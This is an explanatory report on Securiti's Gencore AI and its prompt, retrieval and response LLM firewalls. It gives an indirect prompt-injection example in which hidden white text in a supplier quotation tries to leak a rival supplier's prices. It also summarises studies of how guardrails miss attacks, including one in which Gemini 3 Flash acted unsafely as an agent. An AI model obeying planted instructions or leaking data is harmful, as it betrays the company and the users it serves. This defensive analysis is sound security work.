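Gencore AI doesn't include everything a company needs to run an AI system, and three partners supply most of the rest:

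| Partner's product | What the partner supplies | What Gencore AI supplies |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NIM | Packaged AI models that are ready to run | Company data for the models and controls on its use |
| Databricks | Delta tables for storing data; Mosaic AI for training and running models | Selected and cleaned files, with information about who may read them |
| HPE Private Cloud AI | HPE's storage, computing and cloud software; NVIDIA's computing, networking and AI software | Data loading, permission checks, firewalls and provenance records |

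Securiti announced the NVIDIA integration on the day it launched Gencore AI. The bicycle maker could pick one of NVIDIA's packaged models for its chatbot and connect it to the vector database that holds the contract.

The Databricks integration followed in February 2025. Securiti described two main uses: loading cleaned files into Delta tables to train models in Mosaic AI, and building applications that take account of each user's entitlements. Only the second use keeps the permission check, so customers who train a model on the files rely on the cleaning instead.

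HPE, which makes servers, sells Private Cloud AI as a complete system for companies that want to keep AI on their own premises. Securiti (2024) announced in November 2024 that it would add Gencore AI to that system. According to Jalil, some customers can't move their data to a public cloud quickly because of cost, company policy or regulation, and others want to process it in their own region.

In June 2026 Veeam announced that it and HPE would release "validated designs" for Private Cloud AI, blueprints for putting the products together. The designs are to include Veeam Data Platform and Veeam Kasten to keep AI workloads running and recoverable, and "safe data ingestion" to prepare company data. HPE's AI Essentials software manages model development and deployment. Veeam didn't name Gencore AI in the announcement, but the ingestion part is probably the same technology, since Securiti has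 promoted an article about Private Cloud AI with "Veeam Securiti Gencore AI".

These announcements from Securiti and its partners include endorsements of Gencore AI but no customer results with numbers. Howard Holton of GigaOm predicted at the launch that the product would help speed up companies' use of generative AI. Ariel Amster of Databricks and Patrick Osborne of HPE praised the integrations, but both work for companies that benefit from selling them. Securiti promises that customers can build an assistant "in minutes" but does not name a customer who has done so or report how often the finished assistant answered correctly.

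## How the LLM firewalls check prompts, documents and answers

Gencore AI's permission checks determine which files an LLM may use for each employee, but they don't examine the wording of the prompt, the files or the answer. Securiti's LLM firewalls check that wording at three points between the question and the reply.

### Why a network firewall isn't enough

A network firewall filters traffic by details such as where it comes from and which service it is for. A web application firewall also checks the content of requests and blocks those that match known attacks, such as part of a database command typed into a search box. Neither helps much with a chatbot, because the same employee can send "Summarise the tyre contract" and "List the home addresses of everyone in the warehouse" in the same kind of web request, and both are ordinary English.

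A prompt can contain the same text as a real attack and still be harmless, such as when an employee pastes a suspicious email into the chatbot to ask whether it is a scam. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a test plan from an independent laboratory, describes web application firewalls as following fixed rules and AI security products as estimating intent from context. Estimates are sometimes wrong, so any LLM firewall will probably miss some attacks and flag some harmless text.

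### The three checkpoints

The fullest description of the firewalls is in Securiti's *Security Controls and LLM Firewalls*, part of its training course:

| Firewall | What it inspects | What it looks for | Main actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's prompt and any data sent with it | Sensitive data, phishing, prompt injection, bulk copying of company knowledge, abuse, banned topics, source code | Redact or block |
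| Retrieval | Passages from the vector database | Sensitive data, irrelevant material, indirect prompt injection | Redact, log or block |
| Response | The LLM's answer | Sensitive data, abuse, negative sentiment, irrelevant material, banned topics, source code | Redact or block |

Customers can also write policies that end the session, and Securiti's *LLM Firewall Integration* mentions warnings as a milder step.

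Suppose Lena, who works in purchasing at the bicycle maker, types, "Compare the new quotation from Rolf Berg (mobile 555-0142) with what we pay our other tyre supplier, then draft a reply to him." The quotation contains a line in white type, [HIDDEN INSTRUCTION], meant to get the other supplier's prices into the reply.

The prompt firewall could redact the mobile number before the LLM receives it. The firewall would find nothing else wrong, because Lena's request is genuine and the hidden line isn't in her prompt.

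The search then returns passages from the quotation and from the other supplier's contract. Lena is allowed to read both, so they pass the permission check. The retrieval firewall, which, according to Securiti's launch announcement, sits next to the vector database, inspects the passages before they reach the LLM. If the firewall recognises [HIDDEN INSTRUCTION] as an attack, it can block the instruction. Securiti doesn't say whether this means removing the line, dropping the passage or stopping the request. If the firewall drops the passage, Lena might get a comparison without the new price.

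If the retrieval firewall misses the line, the LLM might put the other supplier's prices in the draft. The response firewall could redact them if the bicycle maker has classified supplier prices as sensitive. But Lena is allowed to see those prices and needs them for her comparison, so the firewall would have to hide them only in the part addressed to Rolf. Securiti doesn't describe a rule that does this, so Lena may have to catch the mistake herself when she reads the draft.

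Securiti says its response firewall blocks answers with negative sentiment. This makes sense for a customer service chatbot, but if Lena asked for a firm complaint about late tyres, the same setting could block a good letter.

### What "context-aware" could add

A general text classifier can recognise a phone number or an insult, but not that "Kestrel" is the bicycle maker's unreleased racing bike. Securiti's firewalls can use that company's classifications and policies from the command graph, so a label on the Kestrel design files could help them recognise the name as confidential. Securiti's *Context-aware LLM Firewalls* also describes ready-made policies that customers can adjust.

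The Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Build AI Prompt Guardrails* says that Microsoft's and Google's tools for preventing data leaks also rely on data classification, and that filters are "blind" without it. These filters depend on accurate labels. If nobody has labelled the Kestrel files, the firewall has no more information about them than a general classifier does.

Securiti hasn't published a test that compares its firewalls with and without this context. The closest available experiment, in *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives little support for the idea. It tested a filter that combined pattern matching, a model for recognising names and a knowledge graph of company information. On a set of invented prompts containing personal data, the filter missed 18 of 60 unsafe prompts, with or without the knowledge graph.

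Desai and colleagues also tested the filter on business scenarios, where company context should matter more. Their percentages correspond to 22 unsafe prompts and 28 harmless ones. The full filter caught 15 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 22 of the harmless ones. Simple pattern matching also caught 15 but wrongly flagged only 14. The researchers say the knowledge graph caused false alarms by flagging company terms in harmless sentences.

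This is weak evidence about Securiti because the test was small and the SafeGPT graph measured similarity to internal documents, while Securiti's graph also records labels and permissions. The paper's headline claim of fewer than 12% false positives also doesn't match its results on the business scenarios. Still, the experiment shows that company context can make a filter worse if the filter treats every mention of a confidential project as a leak.

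The evidence is better for giving a filter clear written policies. *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three general-purpose LLMs identified harmful requests in professional tasks. With definitions of the kinds of harm to look for, Gemini 3 Flash's detection rate rose from 73% to 91% and GPT-5-mini's from 82% to 88%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at about 92%. The definitions covered general harms such as discrimination and financial loss, so the result doesn't show how much a company's own policies would help.

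### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of the most serious security risks in software. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says it used data from thousands of real incidents for its latest list of ten risks in LLM applications. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the new ranking. Securiti's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* still uses the 2025 edition, so this table matches the entries by name:

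| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Firewalls Securiti recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | All three |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | All three |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | None |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Response |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Response |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Prompt |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Retrieval |
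| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Response |

The new name "hidden context exposure" only roughly matches system prompt leakage, which means revealing the developer's standing instructions to the LLM. The new name seems to cover other hidden text too. For the two remaining entries, supply chain risks and misinformation, Securiti recommends other measures, such as checking suppliers and using reliable sources.

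The firewalls are better suited to some of these risks than others. They are well placed to catch a card number in an answer. They would probably miss a poisoned handbook that gives the wrong refund period, because the answer would be polite, relevant and free of sensitive data. Unbounded consumption includes flooding an LLM with requests to run up costs. The response firewall checks an answer only after the LLM has done the work of producing it, so the request limits that Securiti also recommends should help more.

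Excessive agency, which means giving an LLM more power than its task requires, has risen from sixth to third in the ranking. Text filters do little about it because the harm comes from what the system is allowed to do. Securiti recommends tighter permissions instead, and Agent Commander is meant to record how agents use them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Real attacks may be rare among the prompts that employees type, which makes false alarms more important than they first appear. As an illustration, suppose a company's chatbot receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts:

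| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. If a security analyst spends two minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes more than 36 hours. If the filter blocks prompts automatically, it interrupts harmless work 999 times.

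A filter that caught every attack would stop only five more. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help the analyst more, because it would leave about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be real.

The result also depends on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the 100,000 prompts were attacks, the original filter would raise 9,500 real alarms and 900 false ones. Many tests contain an even higher share of attacks, so a product can seem much more precise in a test than in an office.

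### No published error rates for Securiti

Securiti doesn't publish detection rates, false-alarm rates or delay times for any of its three firewalls, and no independent figures appear to be available, so a buyer can't fill in the table above for them.

SecureIQLab's test could have supplied some of the numbers, but no results for Securiti appear to be public as of early December. The laboratory planned to start testing in May 2026 and publish the results on 20 July. It listed Veeam's Securiti AI among 18 products it was considering, but a listed product might not take part.

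The plan is still a useful guide for buyers. Its 32 scenarios include documents with hidden instructions and eight tests for false alarms. For example, a filter shouldn't block security training material that discusses prompt injection, or treat every 16-digit number as a payment card number. A product gets full marks for blocking and logging an attack, but only 25% for logging an attack it lets through.

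SecureIQLab planned to use each product's recommended default settings without custom rules. This makes the comparison fair, but it would show little about whether a company's own classifications improve Securiti's firewalls. Buyers would have to test that with their own labels and documents.

### Tests of similar filters

Researchers have tested other companies' filters, often called guardrails, but none of the tests below included Securiti's. The results therefore show what is typical of such products, but not how well Securiti's filters work.

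*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compared filters for a programming tutor that should give students hints but not complete solutions. The test had 369 attacks and 111 harmless questions, which an LLM helped to write. All the attacks were in the students' own prompts, so the test didn't cover instructions hidden in documents.

| Filter | Attacks missed | Harmless questions blocked | Average delay |
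|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 257 of 369 | 0 of 111 | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Maiorano's layered filter | 171 of 369 | 0 of 111 | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 142 of 369 | 4 of 111 | 74 milliseconds |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | 0 of 369 | 18 of 111 | 1.5 seconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive setting | 9 of 369 | 0 of 111 | About 1.7 seconds |

NeMo's permissive setting gave the best balance of missed attacks and false alarms, but it was also the slowest. Changing NeMo's settings reduced the number of harmless questions it blocked from 18 to none.

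The layered filter raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 111 harmless questions. Maiorano calculates that its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.67%, which would mean nearly 2,700 false alarms in the earlier illustration. The filter also missed 25% of attacks in English and 73% in Brazilian Portuguese. Securiti says its firewalls understand a variety of languages, but an international company should test them in each language its employees use.

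In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) tested a filter made by their company, FutureAGI. It classified 97.2% of 1,000 texts correctly in a prompt injection test, compared with 88.5% for WildGuard and 83% for Meta's LlamaGuard-4. FutureAGI had trained its filter on other examples from the same collections as the test texts, which probably gave it an advantage.

The published scores imply that Protect caught 399 of 411 attacks and wrongly flagged 16 of 589 harmless texts, or 2.7%. At those rates, the chatbot in the illustration would raise about 97 real alarms and 2,700 false ones. Protect did worse at detecting private data, where it wrongly flagged about 15% of harmless texts. This matters for Securiti's customers because all three of its firewalls look for sensitive data. Protect took an average of 67 milliseconds to decide on a text and 667 milliseconds to finish explaining the decision.

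SafePro tested a different problem, harmful instructions from the user. Zhou and colleagues wrote 275 professional tasks, such as preparing a legal memo that plays down a client's privacy violations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% of them and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard detected 10.9%. The general-purpose LLMs, when given the definitions of harm, detected about 90%. A small filter that recognises crude abuse may miss a harmful request in businesslike language. A larger model is better at catching such requests but is usually slower and more expensive.

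### The case for several checks

Determined attackers can get past these filters. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, advises companies to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable limits on what it can access and do. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) argues that prompt filters, data masking and guardrails are all necessary but need a single layer to coordinate them. Securiti's three firewalls share a policy framework, which provides some of that coordination.

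Maiorano's study shows how a second and third check can help. Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that got past the layered filter to a tutor running on GPT-4.1. The model provider's own filter rejected 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. An automatic check found that none produced even part of a solution, though it could have missed subtle leaks.

SafePro gives another reason to keep the check separate from the LLM that does the work. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 91% of the harmful tasks when it only had to judge them, but behaved unsafely on 67% of them when it worked as an agent.

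An extra check helps less if it misses the same attacks as the others. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that filters on LLMs' answers raised few false alarms, largely because the LLMs had already refused harmful requests. When an LLM failed to refuse, the filters didn't reliably catch the harmful answer. The response firewall matters most in that situation, so a buyer should test it on bad answers as well as bad prompts.

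More checks also mean more false alarms. If three firewalls each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, nearly 3% of harmless requests will set off at least one of them. In the illustration, three firewalls would interrupt 2,967 harmless requests, compared with 999 for one firewall.

The delays also add up. Three checks at Prompt Guard's speed would take about 0.2 seconds, while three at NeMo's standard setting would take 4.4 seconds, not counting the LLM's own time. Securiti says its response firewall analyses answers as they stream, which should reduce the wait, but it would still need to hold back some text because it can't recognise a card number from the first four digits. The bicycle maker could save time by using a fast check on its own handbook and a slower one on suppliers' documents, where a hidden instruction is more likely.
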